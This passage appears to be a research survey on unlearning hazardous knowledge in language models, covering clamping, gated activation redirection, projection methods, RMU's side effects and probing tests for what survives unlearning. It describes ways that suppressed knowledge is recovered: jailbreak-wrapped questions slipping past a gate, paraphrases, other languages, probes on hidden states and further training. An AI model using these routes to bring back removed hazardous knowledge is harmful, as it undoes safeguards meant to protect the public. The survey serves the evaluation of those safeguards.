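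In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) deliberately used different features to detect hazardous content and to change the model's behaviour. If any of ten features linked to hazardous biology rises above 0.05, their "refusal clamp" sets a separate feature, associated with refusing requests, to −500. They compared this method with clamping five biology features directly and with RMU, all on the base version of Gemma 2 2B. The last column of the table covers history, geography, human ageing and computer science.

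| Method | WMDP biology | Part of MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Five biology features set to −300 | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal feature set to −500 | 27.2% | 53.5% |

The refusal clamp reduced biology accuracy the most and did the most damage elsewhere. Each row shows the best of several settings, judged by these same scores, so all three methods might do somewhat worse on new questions. Still, pushing along a direction that has nothing to do with biology brought the biology score close to chance.

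Both clamping methods leave the weights unchanged. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who holds the weights can simply switch the clamping off.

### Redirecting only some questions

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) presents GUARD-IT, a method that also leaves the model's weights unchanged. It determines separately for each question whether to change the hidden states.

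Preparing GUARD-IT does not require training the language model. A small separate model turns each forget-set document into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups the documents by topic. For each group, GUARD-IT stores the average of the language model's hidden states at one fairly early layer. It also stores r, the average hidden state for the retain set.

When a question arrives, the small model compares it with each group. If no group is similar enough, the language model runs as usual. Otherwise, GUARD-IT averages the stored vectors of the matching groups to get p, and then projects r out of it:

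v = p − (p·r / r·r) r

In GUARD-IT, projection removes the part of the forget direction that is shared with ordinary text, so that the next step does less damage to ordinary knowledge. GUARD-IT then rescales the remaining direction v to the typical length of a hidden state, subtracts a fraction α of it from the hidden state h, and rescales the result to h's original length.

Suppose h = (3, 4), the rescaled v is (5, 0) and α is 0.2. Subtracting (1, 0) gives (2, 4), and restoring the length of 5 gives about (2.24, 4.47). The component along v has fallen from 3 to 2.24. Projection would have given (0, 4), which has no component along v and a length of only 4. GUARD-IT therefore rotates the hidden state a limited amount away from the forget direction and usually leaves some of that direction in place.

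On Zephyr-7B, GUARD-IT cut accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. Turani and colleagues report 28.20% and 57.50% for RMU. With 1,987 cybersecurity questions, the standard error is about 1 point, so GUARD-IT's score on them is consistent with guessing.

Most of their other tests used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Researchers teach a model the answers, then try to make it forget them. When they applied a single vector to every input, a model with 1 billion parameters lost all its measured usefulness. With the gate, usefulness hardly changed. But the gate caught only 86% of the questions it should have, and 74% when the questions were placed inside common jailbreak prompts. Any question the gate misses goes to the original model, which still has all its knowledge.

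They also tested whether the rotation does more than a refusal would by keeping the same gate but replacing the rotation with an instruction to refuse. The model still assigned high probability to the answers it was meant to forget, so it scored 0.13 for forgetting, compared with 0.68 with the rotation.

Even so, the rotation left evidence of which examples had been unlearned. Before unlearning, five standard attacks identified almost perfectly which TOFU examples the model had trained on (an AUROC of about 1). Afterwards, four of them scored about 0.25, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. That score is still informative, because reversing every prediction turns 0.25 into 0.75. The model now assigned lower probability to the forgotten examples than to examples it had never seen.

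### Projecting out harmful answers

In *Keep CALM and Avoid Harmful Content*, Belo, Soares and Guimaraes (2025) use projection to change how models respond to harmful requests. They start with harmful prompts, each paired with one answer that complies and one that doesn't, and a set of ordinary conversations. They average the last layer's hidden states over each answer and whiten the results, as in LEACE. After removing the average direction of the ordinary answers, they find the K directions that account for most of the remaining variation in the harmful answers.

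CALM rotates the whitened space so that each of the directions in which harmful answers vary most lies along its own axis. Before the model produces each token, CALM sets these axes to zero, reverses the rotation and whitening, and passes the result on. LEACE has a guarantee because it deletes the directions that separate two class averages, but the directions CALM deletes are not necessarily the ones that distinguish harmful answers from safe ones.

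Belo and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. Ideally, deleting directions raises the perplexity of harmful answers and barely changes that of safe ones. For the pretrained version of Llama 3 8B, deleting 20 directions raised the perplexity of harmful answers from 3.92 to 12.87, but it also doubled that of safe answers, from 5.25 to 10.55. The harmful answer had the lower perplexity in 78% of pairs before the deletion and 45% after. For the version of Llama already trained to refuse, this share did not improve, going from 22% to 25%. Gemma models broke down when CALM deleted five directions, with perplexities above 150.

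These experiments concern what a model tends to say. Both answers in a pair respond to the same harmful prompt, so they differ mostly in whether they comply or decline. A model may lose the tendency to comply and still keep every fact it would need to do so. CALM also acts after the last layer, when the model has already finished retrieving stored facts.

Atil and colleagues found a similar division when they tried to unlearn toxic language. Their objective for hazardous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3%. They got reductions of 6 to 24% with a different one, which penalises

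(a₁′·v₁)² + (a₂′·v₂)² + …

Each v is a toxicity direction from a linear classifier trained at one layer, and each a′ is the hidden state for a toxic text's last token at that layer. The penalty is zero when every hidden state is at right angles to its layer's toxicity direction, as it would be after a projection. Each layer needs its own direction because the toxicity direction changes from layer to layer. In Llama 3.1, the directions at most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Training didn't always bring the hidden states to right angles with these directions, and for some late layers of Qwen and Olmo the penalty grew.

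Atil and colleagues conclude that toxicity and dangerous knowledge need different objectives. They show that the knowledge objective works badly on toxicity, but they don't report trying the toxicity objective on knowledge, which would have been close to a test of projection. None of these papers reports testing INLP, LEACE or the projection of a hazard direction on WMDP. The evidence about hazardous knowledge therefore comes from methods related to projection, most of which push along a direction instead of deleting it.

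### The cost of shared directions

Such a test would have to measure damage to related knowledge, because two properties can share part of a direction. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, work out the cost. Let the unit vectors u and v be the directions of properties A and B, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. Projecting out v changes u to u − ρv, and the squared length of what remains is

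‖u − ρv‖² = 1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ²

If ρ = 0.6, deleting B leaves A with √(1 − 0.6²) = √0.64 = 0.8, or 80%, of its original length. If ρ is 0, A is unchanged. If ρ is 1 or −1, A and B lie on the same axis, so deleting B also deletes A.

An oblique projection can avoid this loss, but it lengthens some vectors. For example, if v = (1, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the map that sends (x₁, x₂) to (0.75x₂, x₂) turns v into zero and leaves u unchanged. But it sends (0, 1) to (0.75, 1), which is 25% longer. Samanta and colleagues prove that any linear map that deletes B and preserves A must stretch some vector by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). That factor is 1.25 for ρ = 0.6 and about 7 for ρ = 0.99, and at ρ = 1 no such map exists.

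They tested the worst case, ρ = −1, in a small network that compresses 16 numbers into 4 and then estimates all 16 from those 4. Each input number stands for one feature and is zero 90% of the time. Features A and B have opposite directions on one axis. The table gives averages over 30 such networks. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the output for B now predicts whether B is present no better than chance.

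| Intervention | AUROC for B | Error on A | Average error on all features except B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Delete B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 | 0.0276 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
| Divide B's output by 17 | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Train B's output towards zero | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

Deletion and LEACE both hid B, but both more than doubled the error on A. LEACE's guarantee covers only the prediction of B, so it does not limit the error on A. Training B's output towards zero hid B just as well without harming the other features. This method would be the best in the table by the measures that unlearning papers usually report.

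It was also the only one of these three that left B's contribution to the hidden state intact. Each output is max(0, s + b), where s is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries and b is a constant. The compressing weights in these networks were fixed, so training could only change the output's own weights and constant. It mostly made s + b negative. When Samanta and colleagues restored only the old value of b, the AUROC for B rose from 0.504 to 0.820, recovering about nine tenths of the loss from training. Restoring the output's weights as well brought it back to the original 0.853.

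In the row for dividing by 17, training penalised both the error on B and the size of B's output. The original output divided by 17 best balances the two. This makes B's output very small but doesn't change how it ranks inputs, so anyone who can read small differences can still detect B.

A larger output doesn't prove recovery. Samanta and colleagues also tried replacing the negative values of s + b with their absolute values. B's output grew, but it grew more when only A was present, and the AUROC fell to 0.159. A recovery test therefore needs inputs both with and without the target.

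### When training can change the hidden state

The results changed when training could also alter the compressing weights, as RMU can alter the layers it trains. B's contribution to the hidden state shrank from a length of 0.2000 to 0.0023. Putting back the old constant now did no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.501), and a linear classifier trained on the hidden states got only 0.511, compared with 0.867 when the compressing weights were fixed. A more flexible classifier, made of many small decision trees, still reached 0.722, down from 0.931, so some signal remained even though the first two tests suggested removal. Adding a little random noise to the hidden states reduced this score to 0.502, which shows that the remaining signal was faint.

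Much of the shrinkage came from training on the other 15 features. Even with no loss on B's own output, B's contribution fell to 0.0025, because B interfered with the other outputs and training reduced that interference. When Samanta and colleagues repeated this with B absent from every input, its contribution didn't shrink. If language models behave the same way, training on a retain set of general Wikipedia text would do little to shrink the contribution of hazardous knowledge, because that knowledge rarely appears in it.

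Extending this from a small network to language models is speculative. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that unlearning in language models follows the same pattern, and even small changes to their network altered some of the results. When they added one trainable layer, for example, the AUROC after restoring the constant fell to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression.

When the networks learned their own directions, A and B lay nearly opposite each other on a shared axis in 5% of runs if they occurred independently, and in 48% if they never occurred together.

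### Losses in virology and computer security

RMU's side effects fell mostly on the subjects closest to the forget sets. The table gives the accuracy that Li and colleagues reported on four parts of MMLU before and after RMU.

| Subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 68.1% → 63.2% | 88.9% → 84.0% | 82.6% → 81.3% |
| Virology | 52.4% → 25.9% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% |
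| College computer science | 50.0% → 49.0% | 63.0% → 57.0% | 64.0% → 67.0% |
| Computer security | 65.0% → 45.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 80.0% → 58.0% |

Zephyr and Yi did no better than chance on introductory virology, while their college biology scores fell by at most 5 points. One would expect this if ordinary virology shares much of its representation with hazardous virology and college biology shares less.

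The formula 1 − ρ² doesn't apply directly, since RMU doesn't project anything out. A simpler explanation for the loss of ordinary virology knowledge is that the retain set was general, so training did little to preserve that knowledge. But retain sets closer to the subject had tended to bring the hazardous knowledge back, which suggests that the two kinds of knowledge overlap inside the model.

If the retain set is the cause, projecting out a well-chosen hazard direction might spare introductory virology. If the cause is overlap, the projection would damage virology too, and the damage would grow with ρ². Li and colleagues didn't measure the angle between the hazard and virology directions.

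## How the word-embedding tests carry over to language models

Hard debiasing set the gender component of every neutral word to zero. In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg tested whether gender information remained elsewhere in the vectors. Each of their tests has a counterpart that researchers can use to examine a language model after unlearning.

| Test on word embeddings | Counterpart for a language model | Status |
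|---|---|---|
| Measure the component along the gender direction | Measure the score that unlearning aimed to lower | Routine |
| Cluster the most biased words | Group hidden states without labels | Tried on harmless subjects, a proposal for hazardous ones |
| Predict the bias of unseen words | Train a probe on some facts and test it on others | Tried, including on WMDP biology |
| Count a word's male-biased neighbours | Look for related facts that imply the removed one | Tried on harmless facts, a proposal for hazardous ones |
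| Replace words like "her" and "girl" with first names | Change the question's wording, format or language | Tried, including on WMDP |

The word-embedding tests carry over only loosely to language models, for two reasons. First, gender is a single property, and every word in the 2019 tests was labeled for it, whereas hazardous knowledge consists of many separate facts. Second, a language model computes its hidden states from a prompt, which may already contain what the tester is looking for.

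### The score that training lowered

The nearest equivalent of the gender component is the loss that a method minimises on its forget set. A WMDP score is better evidence than that loss, because RMU trains on documents, while specialists wrote the WMDP questions separately. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *TULIP* that a model could stop reproducing the documents and still answer the questions.

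An early attempt to make a Llama 2 model forget Harry Potter shows how a test of forgetting can mislead when it too closely matches the training. Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned the model on text that replaced the books' vocabulary with generic terms. Their Familiarity score, based on GPT-4's judgment of how well the model continued passages about Harry Potter, fell by 77%. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, objected that a high Familiarity score requires the terms the model had learned to avoid. When they asked trivia questions instead, the unlearned model did better than the original on short answers and nearly as well on questions with two options.

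### Clusters of hidden states

The clustering test is easiest to carry over when the forgotten material is a class. *DECAF* (2026) tests classifiers that have unlearned one of ten classes. It groups their internal vectors into ten clusters and then into nine, to check whether the forgotten class still forms a separate group or has dispersed among the others. It compares the results with those for a classifier retrained without that class.

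A language model has no such list of classes. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, measure instead how tightly the vectors for one subject bunch together. They take the hidden state for a question about Harry Potter and subtract the hidden state for a paraphrase with the identifying names removed. Most of the shared wording cancels, which leaves what the names contribute. They then divide these differences into ten batches, average each batch and calculate

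scatter = 1 − (average squared cosine between the batch averages)

The scatter is 0 if the ten averages all lie on one line and 1 if they are all at right angles to each other. Across ten models, it was on average 0.69 higher for the invented authors in TOFU, whom the models had never encountered, than for Harry Potter.

Missing knowledge may explain only part of this difference. The Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world, while the 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five authors, because TOFU has 20 questions for each. Questions about several people might scatter more even if the model had learned about all of them. Peleg and colleagues also used the layer that separated the two subjects best.

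They then applied their measures to models that had unlearned Harry Potter, Star Wars or Shakespeare. Models with more scatter revealed fewer answers when the prompt included some context (a rank correlation of −0.50), but the direction of the relationship depended on the type of attack.

To be useful for hazardous knowledge, a clustering test would have to separate right answers from wrong ones without labels. Lynch and colleagues used a probe of this kind on the Harry Potter model. Clustering hidden states by subject would not show whether the knowledge remains, because after RMU, hazardous text would form a perfect cluster even if the model could no longer answer any questions about it.

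### Unseen facts

Gonen and Goldberg trained a classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) do much the same with facts. For each layer of an unlearned model, they train a decoder that turns hidden states into words. They train it on 80% of the forget set's questions and answers and test it on the other 20%. One of their forget sets is WMDP biology, rewritten so that the decoder must produce an answer instead of choosing one.

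The word classifier could generalise because all the words shared one property. Facts don't share one, so knowing the capital of France doesn't help with the capital of Peru. A probe trained on some facts can generalise to others only by learning how the model encodes answers, for example along a direction that marks an option as correct. If the probe fails on unseen facts, the model may have lost them or may encode them in another way.

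Facts about the same subject can also overlap. The TOFU forget set that Reisizadeh and colleagues used has 400 questions about 20 authors. A random split would put about 16 of each author's 20 questions in the training part, where the decoder could learn details that help with the remaining four. Putting all of an author's questions in the same part would prevent this.

### Related facts

After hard debiasing, a word's neighbours still hinted at its gender. When a fact is removed from a language model, related facts that remain can imply it outright. An earlier work with the same title, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), gives an example about company ownership. Unlearning made a model's answer that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place in Toronto much less certain, raising its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, from 0.411 to 1.205. But the model's answers were still fairly certain that Oxford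 Properties owns Brookfield Office Properties (0.726) and that this company owns Brookfield Place (0.361).

Some of these inferences are only probable. In another example from the same work, Bridgewater Township's county is removed from the model, but the model still contains the facts that the township borders Bernardsville and that Bernardsville is in Somerset County. Those facts make it likely that Bridgewater is in Somerset County too, but they don't prove it, because neighbouring towns can be in different counties.

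*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) sets a stricter standard called deep unlearning, which requires that nobody can deduce the target fact from the facts that remain. There may be several minimal sets of facts whose removal achieves this, so the developer has to choose what else to delete. More recent tests extend the idea. *GONE* (2026) searches a store of general facts for chains that link, for example, a film to its director and the director to a country. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) builds a network of facts from novels and keeps only the facts that the model can recall correctly and confidently before unlearning.

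Deep unlearning would be hard in biology, because if a hazardous conclusion follows from textbook facts, the developer would have to delete some of the knowledge that the retain set is supposed to protect. Anyone who already knew those facts could draw the conclusion without the model. A test on hazardous knowledge would therefore need to distinguish conclusions that the model draws from those that could merely be drawn from the facts it retains.

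### Other wordings, formats and languages

Hard debiasing worked well on words like "girl" but left first names associated with stereotypes. Unlearning can similarly depend on the wording of the training examples. Kim and colleagues score forgetting by comparing the unlearned model with one that never learned the facts. A high p-value means the test found little evidence of a difference. When they paraphrased the questions, the p-value fell from 0.24 to 0.06 for NPO, a method that lowers the probability of the original answers, but only from 0.89 to 0.81 for their own method. As with the association tests, a p-value doesn't measure the size of a difference.

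The format of a question also affects results on WMDP. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) compares three ways of posing the questions and finds that conclusions about RMU and NPO can change drastically depending on which is used.

Changing the language is a harder test. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into four languages, taught a model the facts in one language, and then made it unlearn them in the same language or another. The table gives the percentage of questions Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly when asked in the language it was taught in.

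| Taught and asked in | Unlearned in | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 93% | 3% |
| English | Chinese | 93% | 86% |
| German | English | 90% | 49% |
| Turkish | English | 99% | 44% |
| Turkish | Russian | 99% | 83% |

Unlearning in one language thus left much of the knowledge available in another. The reverse test, asking in a language the model wasn't taught in, is less informative. The model taught in English answered only 14% of the questions correctly in Chinese before unlearning, so a low score afterwards would be weak evidence that unlearning had removed the knowledge.

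### Detecting the topic is not knowing the answer

In a word embedding, the vector for "nurse" comes entirely from training, so any gender information in it does too. A language model's hidden state also contains information from the prompt. The question "Which virus causes measles?" includes the word "virus", so a probe could label the hidden state as virology even if the model had never learned any virology. A probe that detects the topic is therefore no evidence that the model knows the answer.

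The probe has to predict something that the prompt doesn't give away, such as which of four options is correct. The tester also needs to vary the order of the options, or the probe could do well just by learning that the answer is often C.

Rupa and Andy (2026) met this problem in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* when they looked for traces of memorised text, such as a software licence. A probe could always tell one memorised passage from one control passage from the wording alone. They therefore trained the probe on several pairs of passages and tested it on a pair left out of training. Each pair contained a memorised passage and an unmemorised paraphrase in the same style.

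Style and wording could still help the probe tell memorised text from a paraphrase. To measure this, Rupa and Andy repeated the test with two unmemorised paraphrases. The probe told them apart with up to about 70% accuracy in GPT-2 Medium and 80% in Mistral-7B, where chance is 50%. They subtracted this accuracy from the accuracy on memorised text to avoid counting the effect of wording as memory, which left an average gap of 19 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model.

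### Information a model contains and information it uses

A program can use any information it can decode from a word embedding, but the later layers of a language model may ignore information that a probe can read. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that successful decoding leaves open whether the model uses the information. To find out, researchers have to change or remove the information and watch the output, an approach that *Before the Choice* (2026) traces to work by Elazar and colleagues in 2021.

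Rupa and Andy tried this on Pythia-70M by projecting out the direction their probe used at one layer. The probe's gap at that layer fell from 64 points to 16, but the model still recited the memorised texts. The average probability it gave to each correct token fell by 11% at most. The model evidently didn't depend much on that direction at that layer.

After the direction was deleted, the language model may still have used the same information from elsewhere. Later layers partly rebuilt the signal, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single direction can't establish whether a model needs the information in that direction. Tests on word embeddings had already shown why, since deleting one gender direction left gender information in others.

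The distinction matters most when users can see only the model's outputs. Hidden information is then dangerous only if some prompt can bring it out, so a successful probe is a warning that better prompts might work. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) says that suppression holds against these users under standard conditions, but adversarial prompts may recover the knowledge.

If someone has the weights, answers that a probe can decode matter even if the model doesn't use them. A failed probe offers little reassurance in this case, because the weights may hold knowledge that doesn't reach the hidden states the tester examined. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) concludes from earlier work that this kind of removal doesn't survive later training.

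In small networks, we can see the difference between outputs and weights. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognise combinations of inputs, such as four particular inputs all being true. Researchers can read these networks' weights directly because certain neurons have large weights on exactly the inputs in a combination. For each of three unlearning methods, the team chose settings that stopped a network from recognising one combination but let it still recognise the others.

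They then compared the weights for the forgotten combination before and after unlearning, using a cosine distance that is 0 for the same direction and 1 for a right angle. Two of the methods barely changed the weights' direction, with distances below 0.02. The third, which trains a new network on everything except the forgotten combination, gave a distance of about 1. Testing only the outputs could not have distinguished these cases.

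### Controls

When a change to the hidden states lowers or restores a score, the chosen direction may not be responsible. For example, adding a random direction lowered WMDP accuracy at least as much as adding Dang and colleagues' truth direction. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, systematically used random directions as a control. For each model, they drew eight random directions, matched them in length to the direction being tested and added them at the same layers. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of the random directions. A high threshold makes sense because eight directions give only a rough estimate of how much the effects of random directions vary.

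They also checked whether surface cues could explain the effect. Directions computed from instructions to take or avoid risk seemed to change the models' behaviour, but only 32% of the effect remained after they removed cues such as a general preference for larger quantities.

Kim and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on all of TOFU and another, the reference model, on everything except the forget set. The reference model still predicted 61% of the tokens in the forget set's answers, presumably because many of them are common words or repeat the question. An unlearned model that scores 61% on this test may therefore retain nothing from the forget set. When Kim and colleagues replaced a single hidden state in the reference model with the corresponding one from the fully trained model, accuracy rose to 100%, so the extra 39 points must have come from that hidden state.

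If a model learned the knowledge in its original training, a true reference model would have to be trained from scratch on filtered data. Peleg and colleagues consider this too expensive, so they used invented authors. Such a reference would make the results of Reisizadeh and colleagues easier to interpret, because a decoder may get some answers right by learning what answers on a subject usually look like.

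An untrained network is an easier but weaker control. Rupa and Andy found a gap of 19 points in a version of Pythia-70M with random weights, compared with 32 points in the trained version, so more than half of the apparent trace of memory was present without any training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses a similar control and adds two others: a probe whose only input is which tokens are in the prompt, and a probe trained on random numbers instead of hidden states.

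The probe itself can also be the problem, since a flexible one can memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task in 2019 in which the labels are random. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In *Refit the Probe*, probes identified almost perfectly whether a count was odd or even, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at 50% accuracy, a selectivity of about 50 points. Memorisation can be common. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 426 of the 591 probes that fitted their training data well failed on new examples.

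Simple probes are less prone to memorisation, but they can miss nonlinear information, as linear classifiers did with gender after INLP. Trying several kinds of probe, each with its own control, is safer.

### Two measures of what remains

Tests with different levels of chance are hard to compare directly. A simple solution is to calculate the share of the above-chance accuracy that survives:

surviving share = (score after removal − chance) / (score before removal − chance)

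Gonen and Goldberg don't calculate the share of above-chance accuracy that remains, but their figures for the classifier on hard-debiased vectors give (88.88 − 50) / (98.25 − 50) = 81%. For Zephyr's biology score after RMU, the share is (31.2 − 25) / (63.7 − 25) = 16%.

The second figure has a useful interpretation. Suppose a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest. With four options, its accuracy is k + 0.25(1 − k), so

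k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

On this assumption, Zephyr knew the answers to about 657 of the 1,273 biology questions before unlearning and about 105 afterwards, or 16% as many. We can't tell from the average which 105 these are. They might be the most harmless questions or the most dangerous. This problem doesn't arise in the word-embedding tests, where gender is the only thing to recover.

The share also depends on the right value for chance. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that people who checked 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions judged 20 of them harmless. A model that forgot only the dangerous material would still answer those 20 at its old accuracy, which for Gemma 2 9B was 58%. Its expected score would be

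(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 = 30%

The same calculation for Zephyr, which started at 44.0%, gives 28.0%. Its score after RMU was almost exactly that, at 28.2%, so the estimated surviving share drops from 17% to about 1%. However, the calculation assumes that RMU didn't affect performance on the harmless questions, which is doubtful given how much it lowered Zephyr's score on ordinary computer security.

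A score below chance can still be informative, as it was after GUARD-IT. After one of Rupa and Andy's interventions, a probe put every unseen passage in the wrong class, so its zero accuracy was not evidence of erasure.

The other measure, gap recovered, applies when researchers intervene in an unlearned model to bring the knowledge back:

gap recovered = (score after intervention − unlearned score) / (original score − unlearned score)

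In one experiment with edited activations, a model scored 73.2% originally, 28.0% after unlearning and 53.9% after the intervention. The intervention recovered (53.9 − 28.0) / (73.2 − 28.0) = 57% of the lost score.

This measure becomes unreliable when unlearning lowers the model's score only slightly. If the unlearned model's score had risen from 71.2% to 72.2% after the intervention, the intervention would have recovered 50% of the gap by restoring only one percentage point.

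Accuracy may also rise without any recovery of the forgotten facts, since further training can teach the model the answers afresh or repair damage to its general abilities. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a version of Zephyr that unlearning had almost destroyed. Further training raised its accuracy on the forgotten subject by 17 points, but its general accuracy rose by 28 points, from 26% to 55%. Reports of the gap recovered should therefore include general test scores from before and after the intervention.

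## Evidence from reading hidden states

In 2024 Li and colleagues checked whether hazardous knowledge was still readable inside their unlearned models. For each layer, they trained a linear probe on half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions to pick the right answer from four options, then tested it on the other half. At every layer of Zephyr and Yi, the probe did only slightly better than guessing. They concluded that unlearning had done more than hide the knowledge.

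After INLP, linear classifiers also failed to predict gender from word embeddings, but a neural network still predicted it with 85% accuracy. A linear probe's failure on a language model after unlearning therefore may not mean the knowledge is gone. Researchers have since tried other probes on models treated with RMU and similar methods, and some recover much of the targeted knowledge while others recover almost none.

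### How an output can hide what a hidden state contains

A language model's output layer multiplies the last hidden state by a table of weights to get one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a change to the hidden state that raises every token's score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

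Suppose a hidden state has two entries, a₁ and a₂, and the model has three tokens with the scores

a₁ + a₂, −a₁ + a₂ and a₂

The hidden state (1, 0) gives the three tokens scores of 1, −1 and 0, and (1, 5) gives them scores of 6, 4 and 5. Both sets of scores give probabilities of 67%, 9% and 24%. If a₂ is 5 when the answer to a question is "yes" and 0 when it is "no", nobody can learn the answer from the output, but a probe on a₂ would recover it every time.

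Reisizadeh and colleagues proved a general version. Let v be a direction such that moving the hidden state one unit along it changes the token scores by at most ε, apart from a shift common to all tokens. Each possible answer has an average position along v, and individual hidden states scatter around that position with variance τ². Then

information about the answer in the hidden state ≥ ½ log(1 + N/τ²)

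information about the answer in the output ≤ ε² × (variance of the average positions)

N measures how spread out the average positions are and equals their variance if they are normally distributed. If the variance is 3, τ² = 1 and ε = 0.01, the hidden state contains at least one bit of information about the answer, and the output contains at most 0.0004 bits.

The first bound depends on the layers that compute the hidden state and the second on the output layer, so changing the output layer alone can suppress a model's answers without removing any knowledge. The proof doesn't show that any particular unlearning method works this way. RMU, for example, trains a few early layers and leaves the output layer unchanged. The theorem also treats the scatter as random noise unrelated to the text, whereas a language model always computes the same hidden state for the same text. The three-token example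 doesn't need the assumption of random noise.

### Generating answers from every layer

Reisizadeh and colleagues object that a model can fail a four-option test too easily, since disturbing the ranking of a few letters at one position is enough. Their own probe is a decoder that has to write out the answer. They copy the unlearned model's output layer, attach the copy to an earlier layer, and retrain it on 80% of the forget questions, counting only errors on the answer's tokens. They then test it on the remaining questions.

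One test question comes from MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC articles that a model is trained on and then made to unlearn. It asks what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, and after SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, it answered 2000. Probes at layer 28 gave 2005 in both cases. NPO also cut the model's score for reproducing the articles word for word from 56.3 to 0.3, but probes at several layers still recovered a good deal of the wording.

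On WMDP biology, RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy on Zephyr, 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. But Reisizadeh and colleagues found RMU substantially more vulnerable than the other two when the probe generated free text, so a developer choosing by multiple-choice accuracy would have picked the method that leaked the most.

This probe is also linear up to the softmax, but it has a different task from the 2024 probe and is much larger. On Zephyr, a linear probe that chooses among four options has about 16,000 weights, while an output layer for the model's 32,000 tokens has about 131 million. A probe that large can learn a lot about what answers to biosecurity questions look like. Another language model graded the WMDP answers from 1 to 4 for how much hazardous knowledge they contained, so a plausible but incomplete answer could earn credit. The study describes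 no control probe on a model that never had the knowledge.

The choice of layer also matters. RMU normally leaves Zephyr's first few layers unchanged, so the hidden states before layer 5 are the same as the original model's, and RMU could not have erased anything a probe finds there.

### Training a model against its own probe

As a remedy, Reisizadeh and colleagues propose PARS (Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression), which minimises

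forget loss + α × retain loss − β × (average loss of the best probes)

The last term is new. A probe's loss is low when the probe can recover the forgotten text, so subtracting that loss rewards the model for making even well-trained probes fail. The forget loss was NPO's, and placing probes at four layers added about two hours of training.

The table gives their results on TOFU, the set of invented authors. The first three columns show the percentage of forget questions that the model answered correctly, so lower is better.

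| Method | One answer | 64 sampled answers | After further training | Questions to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7 | 84.3 | – | 30.9 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 | 20.4 | 29.6 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 76.4 | 22.4 | 32.2 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 | 26.4 | 35.4 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 73.7 | 20.4 | 34.7 |

PARS did best when the model answered once, but only tied with NPO after further training. With PARS, the model still gave at least one correct answer in 64 samples for about three quarters of the questions.

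On MUSE-News, PARS's advantage appeared mainly after further training on some of the forgotten text. Word-for-word recall then rose to 26.8 with PARS, 35% lower than the 41.3 with SAM, a method designed to resist such training. The score for questions about the articles was 45.3 with PARS, 10% lower than the 50.1 with SAM. (The paper's text gives these differences as 61% and 19%, which doesn't match its table.) Reisizadeh and colleagues tested PARS only on invented biographies and news, so its effect on hazardous knowledge is unknown.

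Debiasing researchers had already tried training against an adversary. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained one network to classify tweets and a second, the adversary, to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the first network's internal vectors. They also trained the first network to make the adversary fail. In one experiment, the adversary's accuracy at predicting race fell to 49.0%, no better than chance. They then froze the vectors and trained a new classifier with the adversary's design on the same tweets, and it predicted race with 56.0% accuracy. On tweets that had played no part in the training, a new classifier reached 59.7%.

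The other experiments gave similar results. The table's last column shows the share of above-chance accuracy that remained. "Mentions" means predicting whether a tweet mentions another user.

| Task and hidden attribute | New classifier, ordinary training | New classifier, adversarial training | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 41% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 61% |
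| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 84% |
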